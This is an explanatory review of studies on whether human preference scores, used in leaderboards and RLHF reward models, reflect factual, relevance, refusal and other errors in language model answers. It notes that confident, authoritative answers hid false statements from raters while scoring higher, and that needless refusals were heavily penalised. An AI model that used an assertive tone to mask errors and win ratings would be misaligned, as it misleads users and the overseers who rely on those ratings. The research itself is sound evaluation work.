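# Do human preference scores capture factual and other errors in language model outputs?

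## What do a preference score and an error annotation each record?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Most prompts have no single right answer, so developers ask people to judge the replies. Usually they ask for one overall judgement, called a preference score, of how good a reply is or which of two replies is better. Public leaderboards rank models by these scores, and developers use them to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

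A single answer can contain several kinds of error, such as a false date, a digression or a refusal of a harmless request. In error annotation, an annotator checks the answer against a list of defined errors and records whether each one is present, and sometimes where. A preference score and an error annotation of the same answer can therefore record very different things. Rankings and training mostly use the overall score alone, so it matters how much that score reflects the errors in an answer.

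### One prompt, two answers

Suppose the prompt is "When did the Eiffel Tower open to the public, and how tall is it?" Answer A is two tidy sentences: the tower opened in 1887 and stands 330 metres tall. Answer B has the right year, 1889, and the same height, then adds a paragraph about restaurants nearby. (In 1887 the builders had only just begun.)

One person, with no special knowledge of Paris, judges the answers overall. A rating is a number for each answer taken by itself, here from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). A pairwise preference is a choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Both count as preference scores. A second person fills in an error checklist. The results might look like this (all of them invented):

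| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Pairwise preference | preferred | not preferred |
| False statement? | yes | no |
| Off-topic material? | no | yes |
| Any other listed error? | no | no |

The first person slightly preferred A because it was short. The choice shows this preference, but the ratings are too coarse to show it. Neither shows that the year was wrong.

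Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used separate groups of crowdworkers (online workers paid per judgement, without special training in the subject) to give preference scores and to annotate errors. They asked the raters to imagine having sent the prompt themselves, consider how happy they would be with each answer, and apply whatever criteria they thought important. A rater could follow these instructions without checking any facts. They gave the annotators a list of ten possible errors and asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each error separately, so that a correct but irrelevant answer would still pass on factuality.

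Ratings and choices can also disagree with each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model of that year. Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7, and separately picked the better of two or called them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into implied choices (a 5 beats a 4) and compared these with the direct choices. The two methods gave different results in about 59% of 500 human comparisons. The higher-rated answer lost the direct choice in only 14.2% of comparisons; in the rest of the mismatches, one method had a tie and the other a winner. Some of the disagreement is ordinary noise. Agreement between one annotator's choices and the majority of three others was only 62.7%, even with half credit where one side had called a tie.

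What a preference score records also depends on the answers the annotator can give. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale that the AI company Anthropic used for its early Claude models. The scale ran from "A is much better" to "B is much better" and had no midpoint, so the annotator had to prefer one response. Other interfaces allow a tie.

A choice between two answers doesn't record how good either one is, so two excellent answers and two terrible ones can produce the same vote. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, therefore offers a "both are bad" button beside the votes for A, for B and for a tie. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used that button to test whether people's standards change. They analyzed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models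 whose versions had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

Chen and colleagues model each voter as having a quality threshold and rejecting both answers when the better one falls below it. On this account, voters either raised their thresholds or looked harder and noticed more flaws, and either change would make them judge the same answer more harshly. A "bad" verdict from 2023 is therefore hard to compare with one from 2024, while "A is better than B" seems to have kept its meaning.

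### From choices to a score

To turn many pairwise choices into one number per model, evaluators use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952. Each model has a strength, s, and the chance that a voter prefers A to B depends on the gap between the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If the strengths are equal, the chance is one half. Adding 10 to every strength doesn't change the chance, because the formula uses only the differences between strengths. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

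If model A beats model B in 75 votes out of 100, the odds are three to one, and the formula gives s_A − s_B = ln 3, or about 1.10. If B beats a third model, C, in 60 votes out of 100, then s_B − s_C = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With s_C set to zero, A has a strength of about 1.50. The formula predicts that A will beat C about 82% of the time, although nobody has compared them. This is very useful when there are hundreds of models and most pairs are rarely compared. But the formula uses only who won each vote, so s_A is the same whether voters chose A for its accuracy or its charm.

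Arena is the best-known leaderboard of this kind. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and announced its present name in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes, and then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official ranking. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked voters to compare answers rather than score each one because a crowd of strangers is unlikely to share one grading standard. They had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and in 2026 Arena reported a total of more than 82 million.

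Arena scores models on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, lists two Google models at the top of the general ranking for the last full week of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. A seven-point lead corresponds to winning about 51 of every 100 decisive votes, and this gap is within the margin of error.

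Arena acknowledges that checking claims by hand is slow and that votes may not always reflect factuality. Its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes an optional ranking, added by July 2026, that combines votes with the results of automated fact-checking.

RLHF puts the same kind of data to a different use. It has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer keeps a record of which answer won.
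2. The developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training pushes the number for the winning answer above the number for the losing one, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward model's outputs in place of the strengths.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces answers to which the reward model gives high numbers.

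In the second step, the penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the chance that the formula assigns to the recorded winner. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, P is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. If it scores the winner two points higher, P is 0.88 and the penalty drops to 0.13. In the Eiffel Tower pair, the winner was the answer with the wrong year, so the penalty falls as the reward model learns to put that answer ahead. The label records only which answer won, not that it was better apart from the date. One such pair will do little harm, but a consistent tendency to prefer answers with errors across many thousands of pairs could do much more.

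According to Lambert, a reward model's single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the judges' habits. His textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as proxy objectives, or stand-ins for what developers actually want. He says almost everyone trains on pairwise choices, reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

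### What goes on the checklist

Error lists vary from study to study, but six types come up again and again.

| Error type | What the annotator asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Is a statement false of the world, whatever the prompt said? | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887." |
| Inconsistency | Does the answer misstate what the prompt or source text says? | The article puts the ticket at 36 euros; the summary has 26. |
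| Relevance | Does the answer include material that the request did not call for? | A paragraph on restaurants in reply to a question about height. |
| Fluency | Are there mistakes of grammar or spelling? | "The tower have opened in 1889." |
| Reasoning | Does a step fail to follow from the steps before it? | "It opened in 1889, so in 2026 it is 127 years old." |
| Refusal | Does the answer turn down a reasonable request? | "I'm sorry, I can't discuss buildings." |

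The error types can overlap. The tower is 137 years old in 2026, so the faulty subtraction also produces a false statement, and an annotator could reasonably mark it as both a reasoning error and a factual error. Existing lists are least consistent in how they handle reasoning errors. Hosking and colleagues have no category for them, and their closest one is self-contradiction. *HAD* (2025), a classification of model errors, comes closer by separating facts the model recalls incorrectly from facts it combines incorrectly, for instance by reversing cause and effect.

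Factual errors and inconsistencies with a source are easy to confuse, because most source texts are true, so an answer that departs from one is usually false as well. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary says the regulator rejected it. The summary is both inconsistent with the article and factually wrong.

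When a source is false, an output can be inconsistent with it but factually correct. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave models data containing deliberate falsehoods and told them to use only those data and keep every value exactly. One record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year, so its output had an inconsistency error but no factuality error. Conversely, if a tourist leaflet wrongly says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 and a summary repeats the date, the summary is faithful to the leaflet but factually wrong.

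Human judges who have the source can find an inconsistency by reading carefully, but they may not notice a false statement about the world until they check it elsewhere. Some statements cannot be checked at all. Arena counts a claim about a president's age as checkable, but not a claim that the president is doing a good job.

Much of the literature uses "hallucination" for both factual errors and inconsistency errors. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations, and "faithfulness error" is a common name for an inconsistency error. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, also counts an answer that misreads the question as a faithfulness hallucination. Error rates from two studies may therefore differ only because the studies counted different things. Under *HalluScore*'s rules, a clumsy answer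 that contains the correct information has no hallucination, so fluency does not affect the count.

The simplest annotation is a yes or no, which doesn't distinguish a misplaced comma from a paragraph of gibberish. Some projects record more detail. In *JuICE* (2026), which deals with cultural and linguistic errors, two native speakers independently highlight the faulty words, name the type of error, explain it, and rate its criticality as high, medium or low. An error stays in the final data only if every human validator agrees it is one. Machine translation evaluators mark errors and their severity in much the same way. Annotating in this detail takes time, which is one reason the single score remains so popular.

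### Why a score cannot be read backwards

Suppose a faultless answer to the Eiffel Tower question would average 4.5 over many raters, and a false date and an off-topic paragraph each lower that average by 0.3. An answer with either fault alone averages 4.2, so someone who sees only the score cannot tell which fault the answer has. Better raters would not solve this. Six yes-or-no error types allow 64 combinations, but the average of four ratings from 1 to 5 can take only 17 values, so some combinations must share a score.

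The same 0.3-point drop in the average could arise in more than one way. Perhaps only three raters in ten noticed the false date, and each took off a full point. Or perhaps all ten noticed it, but seven thought it too trivial to deduct a point for. Raters need help with checking in the first case, but not in the second, where most of them saw the error and didn't much care.

If researchers have both preference scores and error annotations for a large set of answers, they can estimate an error's weight, which is how far the overall score falls, on average, when that error is present and the other errors are held fixed. People who argue over whether preference scores "capture" errors can mean three different things by the word.

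In the weakest sense, a preference score captures an error if the error changes the score at all. Any weight reliably above zero is enough, and both errors in the invented example meet this standard.

In a stricter sense, a score captures an error only if the error changes the score in proportion to its importance. Ratings alone can't settle whether this happens, because someone has to decide how important each error is and for whom. A wrong opening year matters a lot to a pupil in a history exam but hardly at all to a tourist. Equal weights of 0.3 would still arguably be a failure here, because a reader can see that the restaurant paragraph is irrelevant and skip it, but can't spot the wrong year in the same way.

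In the most demanding sense, a score captures an error only if one can identify the error from the score. This is impossible for a single answer with an unknown mix of faults, however large the weights are. It is more realistic when the answers differ in little except correctness, as with short replies to arithmetic questions, because a low score then has only one likely cause.

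## Which errors lower an overall score, and by how much?

Hosking and colleagues estimated how much weight each error carried by comparing overall scores with error checklists, both of which they collected in 2023. They presented the results in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and concluded that overall scores reflect a fairly wide range of errors but under-represent factual errors and misreported sources. The models they tested are long obsolete, so the error rates below are out of date. The weights may be less outdated because they describe human judges rather than models.

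### The experiment

The prompts came from three collections. Some gave a news article to summarize, others gave a product's title and specification and asked for a description that would help sell it, and the rest were questions from the instruction site wikiHow, such as how to make sloe gin. Four models of the day answered them: Falcon 40B, MPT 30B, and two sizes of Command, a commercial model from Cohere, where Blunsom and Bartolo worked. (The numbers give sizes in billions of parameters.) The researchers treated the human-written texts in the collections, such as professional summaries of the news articles, as a fifth system. This gave them 900 outputs, 180 per system.

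The researchers recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a site that supplies paid participants for research. One group answered yes or no to each of the ten items on the checklist, and the other rated each output from 1 to 5. Participants earned 60 pence for checking a pair of outputs and 30 pence for rating a pair. Everyone saw two outputs for the same prompt at a time, because earlier research had found that raters agree more when they can compare. Each output received four ratings and four completed checklists. The researchers averaged the ratings and took the majority answer for each checklist item.

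The ten items were factuality, inconsistency, relevance, fluency, refusal, repetition, harm, formatting (the output doesn't follow a layout or length specified in the prompt), contradiction (parts of the output conflict with each other) and scope (the output poses as a person or offers to do something a chatbot can't, such as making a phone call).

The researchers collected five duplicate annotations for 200 of the pairs and measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, on which 1 is perfect agreement. Scores ranged from 0.64 for factuality to 0.94 for refusal. Checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal. AC1 also tends to be high for rare errors, because most annotators answer "no" regardless of what they have read. Two people who each marked a random 16% of outputs as false would reach 0.64 by chance. The factuality labels are presumably better than random, but they are still quite noisy.

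### The weights

Hosking and colleagues then predicted each output's average rating from its error labels:

predicted score = b − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − … − w₁₀x₁₀

Here b is the predicted score of an output with no listed error. Each x is 1 if the annotators marked that error and 0 if they didn't, and each w is the error's weight in points. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the real scores. The researchers used a variant called the Lasso, which adds a penalty proportional to the size of each weight. A weight stays at exactly zero unless it improves the predictions by enough to offset its penalty. The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers chose 0.01.

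Six of the ten errors received a weight. The weights in the table are those Hosking and colleagues reported, and the shares are averages over the five systems.

| Error type | Share of outputs marked | Weight (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.9% | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 2.6% | 0.76 |
| Relevance | 5.2% | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 2.8% | 0.53 |
| Factuality | 6.0% | 0.35 |
| Inconsistency | 5.7% | 0.21 |
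| Contradiction | 1.6% | 0 |
| Fluency | 1.1% | 0 |
| Scope | 0.7% | 0 |
| Harm | 0.3% | 0 |

A needless refusal lowered an output's overall score by nearly one point out of five. In *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, Hosking (2024) finds it unsurprising that refusals lower scores, since it is annoying to ask for a banana cake recipe and get an apology, but he was struck by the size of the effect. A refusal usually contains nothing else useful, so the effect partly reflects the lack of any answer.

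Refusals also lowered ratings in a much larger dataset. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed PRISM, a public collection from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. They counted refusal and disclaimer phrases in each answer and compared answers to the same prompt. Answers with one standard deviation more of these phrases were rated 2.14 points lower on average, with length, layout, relevance and several other features held fixed. The penalty was smaller in conversations about controversial topics, perhaps because people find some reticence reasonable there.

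Formatting and repetition errors are easy to see, and both had substantial weights. The two overlap somewhat. An output that keeps repeating itself will often exceed the length the prompt asked for. When Hosking and colleagues left repetition out of the regression, the weight of formatting rose from 0.76 to 0.88, and when they left formatting out, the weight of repetition rose from 0.53 to 0.66. Irrelevant material had a weight of 0.60, almost twice that of a false statement.

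Crowdworkers marked factuality and inconsistency errors more often than any others, yet these had the two smallest weights above zero. The factuality weight was fairly stable, staying between 0.32 and 0.40 whichever other error the researchers left out of the regression. The inconsistency weight was much less stable, rising from 0.21 to 0.33 without factuality and to 0.48 without relevance. The second change more than doubled the weight, although Hosking and colleagues call the changes minor in general. Answers that misreport their source are often off topic as well, and the regression attributed most of the two errors' shared effect to relevance. The claim that inconsistency counts for very little is therefore weaker than the same claim about false facts.

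A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how much of an output is wrong. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) instead counted errors, using 5,000 pairwise choices between summaries of Reddit posts from a dataset that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-4 split each summary into single facts and checked each fact against the post, so what the paper calls hallucinations are inconsistency errors. The researchers then applied the Bradley–Terry model to traits of the summaries. Whenever one summary beat another, each trait of the winner counted as beating each trait of the loser, excluding traits that both summaries had.

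Having "many" invented facts, meaning more than two, was the least favoured trait, and having two was among the ten least favoured. Having a single invented fact was in neither the top ten nor the bottom ten, and Hu and colleagues judge that such middling traits make little difference to quality. Their trait strengths are not regression weights, because the method does not hold other traits fixed, and GPT-4's hallucination checks were right only 89% of the time. Even so, if most of the factual errors in the Hosking experiment were isolated, one would expect them to have a low average weight.

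By this model, a factual error lowered an output's rating by 0.35 points, slightly more than the 0.30 points between the best-rated and worst-rated of the five systems. The effect on the average rating was much smaller, because few outputs were marked as having a factual error. Multiplying 0.35 by the share of outputs marked gives 0.02 points, so removing every false statement that the crowdworkers found would have raised the average from 3.65 to 3.67. Removing all ten kinds of error would have raised it to about 3.77, which means that most of the gap between a typical rating and a perfect 5 came from something other than the errors on the checklist.

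### Rare errors and zero weights

The four errors with zero weight were also the rarest, so the zeros aren't evidence that people tolerate bad grammar or harmful advice. Hosking and colleagues give the same warning, and would expect fluency and harm to affect scores wherever they occur. Rarity is a bigger problem in a Lasso than in ordinary regression.

Suppose an error occurs in a share p of outputs, really lowers the score by β points, and has a label uncorrelated with the other labels. The variance of a yes-or-no label is p(1 − p). Raising the weight w by a tiny step improves the fit in proportion to p(1 − p)(β − w), and the same step adds to the charge in proportion to α. (This assumes the usual software form of the Lasso, in which the fit term is half the average squared error.) The Lasso stops where the two are equal, at

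w = β − α / (p(1 − p))

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. For factuality, with p = 0.06, the charge removes 0.01/0.0564, or about 0.18 points. For an error in 1% of outputs it removes 0.01/0.0099, or about one point. A grammatical mistake that cost an answer a full point could therefore get a weight of zero.

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, worked out this effect in general and tested it on simulated data. They gave 20 yes-or-no predictors the same true weight of 1 but made the yes-no split progressively more lopsided across them. The estimated weight for the predictor with a 99-to-1 split was consistently zero.

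That result holds when the labels go into the regression as plain zeros and ones. Many analysts first standardise each label by dividing it by its standard deviation. The penalty then lowers the weight by only α/√(p(1 − p)), or 0.04 points at 6% and 0.10 points at 1%. Hosking and colleagues do not mention standardising, and they describe each weight as the expected fall in the score when the error is present. That description fits plain labels, but it could also apply to standardised ones if the weights were converted back to points. The next table gives the largest true weight that the penalty could have reduced to zero in each case.

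| Error type | Outputs marked, out of 900 | Largest hidden weight, plain labels | Largest hidden weight, standardised labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | about 14 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Fluency | about 10 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Scope | about 6 | 1.51 | 0.12 |
| Harm | 2 or 3 | 3.61 | 0.19 |

With plain labels, a harmful output could have lost almost the whole range of the scale, and harm could still have received no weight. Standardising the labels would remove most of this problem, but it wouldn't add data. If the ratings of otherwise similar outputs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an average over ten outputs has a standard error of about 0.25, so a fluency weight of 0.3 could easily go undetected.

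Accounts of how rare these errors were also differ. In the paper, Hosking and colleagues write that all four types occurred in less than 1% of outputs, but in their table contradiction and fluency errors are slightly more common than that. Hosking writes in his later article that there were no scope, fluency or harm errors, but the table has a few of each.

Shrinkage cannot explain the low weight of factuality. Factuality was the most common error, so shrinkage reduced its weight less than that of any other error type. Undoing the shrinkage, assuming plain and uncorrelated labels, raises the weight of factuality from 0.35 to about 0.53 and that of refusal from 0.95 to about 1.49. Refusal then weighs 2.8 times as much as factuality, compared with 2.7 times before.

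Fluency seems to matter when answers differ in it. In the Reddit comparisons, fluency was the fourth most favoured trait, behind serving the same purpose as the original post, being unambiguous and matching the post's style. Having no invented facts came seventh. In Chen and her colleagues' reanalysis of PRISM, answers with fewer mechanical defects, such as breaking off in mid-sentence or repeating phrases, received higher ratings.

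There is no similar evidence for reasoning errors. The nearest item on the checklist is contradiction, one of the four with a weight of zero, so the experiment shows almost nothing about how much reasoning errors lower an overall score.

### What the error labels measured

The weights are based on errors that crowdworkers marked, and crowdworkers miss some. When the researchers checked a later batch of outputs themselves, they found several times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers had. Missed errors reduce a weight because the outputs containing them are counted as error-free and lower that group's average score.

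As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of outputs contain a false statement that lowers the score by 0.5 points, crowdworkers mark only 6% of outputs as containing one, and 80% of those marks are correct. Then 80% of the marked outputs and about 16% of the unmarked ones contain a false statement. The two groups' average scores differ by 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.16), or about 0.32 points, instead of 0.5.

On the other hand, the errors that crowdworkers do mark are probably the conspicuous ones, which the people giving overall ratings are likely to notice too. False statements that nobody spotted may have lowered scores even less than the marked errors did. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

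Annotators also marked errors that weren't there. To test whether annotators were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some distractors, which were outputs from the same model that answered a different prompt. An annotator might see a question about gin followed by a description of a kettle. Annotators gave the distractor a lower overall rating than the genuine output more than 97% of the time. They also correctly marked distractors as irrelevant and inconsistent with the prompt more often. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting hardly changed.

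But annotators also marked distractors as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither error depends on the prompt. A true statement about kettles is still true in response to a question about gin, and under their instructions annotators should have passed it. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgements of separate qualities. Annotators may have quickly formed the impression that the answer was bad and then expected to find errors in it.

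Part of the result may reflect reasonable judgments by annotators. If the prompt gives the specification of a lamp and the answer says "it holds 1.7 litres", an annotator could fairly take this as a false claim about the lamp. The extra marks for self-contradiction are harder to explain this way.

A halo effect would make the factuality weight too high. When an answer is poor for some other reason, raters give it a low score and annotators may wrongly mark it as false. The regression then attributes some of the low score to factuality, unless another checklist item accounts for the poor impression. Missed errors have the opposite effect, so the reported weight of 0.35 could be too high or too low.

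### Scores from people who have just checked

The error annotators also gave every output an overall score at the end of the form. For almost every type of error, their scores were more closely related to the error labels than the other group's were. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which people who have just searched an answer for particular errors give those errors more weight when scoring it overall. They therefore call the annotators' scores "biased" and use the other group's scores in the regression.

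The comparison doesn't isolate priming, though, because when the same people supply both the label and the score, their mistakes affect both. An annotator who wrongly believes that a date is false will mark an error and also give a lower score, which strengthens the correlation even if the checklist didn't change anyone's priorities. A cleaner test would use error labels from a third group to compare scores from people who had just checked for errors with scores from people who hadn't. This would be worth running because many datasets collect all their judgements from the same person, including HelpSteer, a series of rating datasets from Nvidia in which correctness and overall helpfulness are closely correlated.

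Falcon 40B scored higher than MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76, among people who only gave ratings, but MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66 among people who first went through a checklist of errors. The checklist group's ranking is closer to the error counts, since annotators marked fewer errors in MPT's outputs on eight of the ten types. Ordinary preference data come from people who rate without a checklist.

Hosking and colleagues report that the human-written texts had the lowest overall scores of the five systems. That holds only for the checklist group, where the human texts scored 3.50, just below the larger Command at 3.51. Among people who only gave ratings, the human texts scored 3.62 and came third.

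### Comparing whole systems

Falcon 40B had both the highest rating and the fewest factuality errors, at 4.17% of its outputs. This is weak evidence against the claim that ratings neglect facts, because its lead in factuality could easily be chance. With 180 outputs per system, 4.17% is seven or eight outputs, and the next-best system, the larger Command, had nine. The human-written texts had the most factuality errors, at 8.33%, but still had the third-highest rating.

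Accuracy probably does not explain Falcon's top score, given the other columns of the table. Falcon had the highest rates of irrelevance, formatting and scope errors, and nearly the highest rate of inconsistency. Applying the reported weights to the error rates predicts that Falcon would score about 0.10 points below MPT, but it scored 0.03 points above. Unless the gap is noise, raters must have liked something about Falcon's outputs that the checklist did not cover.

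Five systems are far too few to show whether more accurate models get higher ratings. The regression uses 900 outputs, so it is much better evidence of how far each type of error lowers the overall score.

### Is the factuality weight too low?

Hosking and colleagues showed that factual errors weighed less in overall scores than refusals, bad formatting, irrelevance and repetition. One can reasonably argue that the raters had it about right. A refusal gives the user nothing, whereas a guide to making sloe gin that misstates when sloes ripen is still useful, and many people would give it a 4. The yes-or-no label for factual errors puts that slip in the same category as a dangerous dosage error in a medical answer, so if small slips far outnumber serious errors, the average weight should be low.

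Hosking replies that factual accuracy is critical in most applications, especially in business. A rater's annoyance is also a poor guide to how much harm an error does. Refusals were the most annoying failure here, but a user who gets one can rephrase the request or try another model, whereas a user who gets a false statement may act on it.

Before the PRISM participants rated any answers, they scored the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Chen and colleagues report averages of 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality and 86.8 for fluency, but only 54.2 for reflecting the user's own values. If we take these stated priorities as the standard, factuality should affect an overall score about as much as any other quality on the list.

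Stated importance is a limited guide to ratings, however, because someone who calls factuality very important in general may still forgive one wrong date. These priorities also predicted little about the ratings when the researchers measured each quality from the text itself. People who ranked a quality higher gave its textual measure only 0.09 points more weight on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers measured factuality by the density of numbers and capitalised words, which has little to do with truth, so PRISM can't be used to estimate how much a false statement lowers a rating.

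In a stronger test, researchers would grade each error by its seriousness, point it out to half the raters, and compare the two groups' scores. If a serious error lowers the score by 0.35 points among uninformed raters and by 1.5 among informed ones, the ordinary score is too lenient by the raters' own standards. If it lowers the score by 0.35 in both groups, the uninformed raters noticed the error but gave it little weight.

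Even informed raters may be the wrong people to ask. The raters in the Hosking experiment judged each answer as if they had sent the prompt. For the product descriptions, that meant imagining themselves as the seller, who may be content with a flattering falsehood. The falsehood harms the buyer, but the experiment did not ask buyers. To measure that harm, researchers would have to let people act on the answers, by choosing a product or following the instructions, and record what went wrong.

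## Do evaluators find the errors when they are told to look for them?

The weights that Hosking and colleagues estimated depend on the accuracy of the crowdworkers' error labels. In a second experiment, the researchers labeled some outputs themselves and compared the results. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up, but they marked only 4.3% of ordinary outputs as factually wrong, while the researchers marked 20.3%. If all the crowdworkers' marks were correct, their detection rate (the share of real errors that an evaluator notices) was about 21%.

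### Confident and hesitant answers

The researchers suspected that people are more likely to believe a statement if it sounds confident. They generated 1,500 new outputs from the same three prompt collections as before, using the four models from the first experiment and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. For most of the outputs, they added an instruction that the annotators never saw. In one version, they told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. In another, they told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. In a third, they asked for simple words, as one would use with a child, and in a fourth, for an expert's long words and technical terms. The baseline outputs had no added instruction.

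One group of crowdworkers rated the outputs overall, a second checked them for seven types of error, and a third rated how assertive and how complex they were. The researchers dropped harm, fluency and scope, which had been too rare in the first experiment. They also checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error, because the hidden instructions might change how many errors the models actually made.

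The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The table excludes refusals, as the researchers did in their main comparison.

| Hidden instruction | Factuality: crowdworkers | Factuality: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
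| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

By the crowdworkers' labels, the authoritative outputs were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least. By the researchers' labels, the cautious outputs were the most accurate and the authoritative ones were much less so. For every 100 cautious outputs that the researchers marked as false, the crowdworkers marked about 57. The figure for authoritative outputs was 9. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' labels would have chosen the authoritative style for its accuracy, although the researchers found false statements in about twice as many authoritative outputs as cautious ones.

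Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. When they asked for a sloe gin recipe in the cautious style, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin, described how to make ordinary gin, and suggested a recipe website.

### How strong is this evidence?

The researchers checked only a small number of outputs. They report only the total, 300, but their percentages fit 48 cautious, 59 baseline and 57 authoritative outputs, which is what remains of 60 in each condition after removing refusals. If so, they found factual errors in 6, 12 and 14 outputs respectively. The crowdworkers' percentages seem to cover all of the roughly 300 outputs in each condition, since some are too low to come from a sample of 59. Each comparison is therefore between the crowdworkers' rate on a large sample and the researchers'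 rate on a much smaller subset of it.

The researchers' rate for factuality errors exceeded the crowdworkers' by about 16 points in the baseline outputs and 22 points in the authoritative ones. Sampling error alone would typically produce a difference of about 8 points between two such gaps, so the extra 6 points could easily be chance. The difference between cautious and authoritative outputs is better supported, because the gap grew from about 5 points to 22, an increase of a little over twice the sampling error. The gap for inconsistency errors also grew, from 6 points to 17. Hosking and colleagues report similar factuality gaps when refusals are included: 5.0 points for cautious outputs, 15.5 for baseline and 20.8 for authoritative.

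Crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in simple outputs as in complex ones. Hosking and colleagues conclude from their own labels that complex outputs contained fewer, but they marked errors in about 11 of 59 complex outputs and about 15 of 60 simple ones, which is no evidence of a difference.

It is much more certain that crowdworkers missed most factual errors than that tone made them miss more. With 12 errors in 59 baseline outputs, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 32%, and even 12% is nearly three times the rate crowdworkers reported. Across all five conditions, there were about 58 errors in 283 outputs, or 20%, while the rates crowdworkers reported average below 5%.

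This assumes that the researchers' labels are right. Hosking and colleagues call the labels a useful estimate but admit that they are not strictly unbiased. The researchers expected confident prose to hide errors, and they would have been able to tell from an output's tone which instruction the model had received. If they searched the authoritative outputs harder, that would explain part of the extra gap. They may also have missed some errors, in which case the true detection rate is even lower.

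Assertive outputs also received better overall scores. Overall scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Separate groups gave the overall scores and the assertiveness ratings, so the correlation can't come from one person's impression of a response affecting both. But the third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good answer is naturally more persuasive than a bad one. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause because the researchers used them to set the tone. The authoritative instruction raised scores only slightly above the baseline, while the cautious outputs got the lowest scores. Many of the cautious outputs were full or partial refusals, so some of the penalty was for not helping.

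### Why checkers miss errors

Crowdworkers have little time to check for errors. They were paid 60 pence a pair and earned a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both outputs, look up any facts, and answer every item on the checklist twice. The errors can be very small. One baseline recipe for sloe gin calls for 500 grams of "sloes (prune plums)", but sloes and prune plums are different fruits. A reader who didn't know this would have to stop at the detail in brackets and look it up.

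Lack of time for research can't be the whole explanation, because annotators also missed errors that took no research to find. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the authoritative outputs, while the crowdworkers found it in 1.2%. Crowdworkers also missed most inconsistencies with the source text. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports the same problem in DeFacto, a collection of human explanations of errors in summaries. The explanations often left errors out, so the paper's researchers re-annotated the summaries, with a language model suggesting further possible errors. They still could not decide whether some of the candidates were errors.

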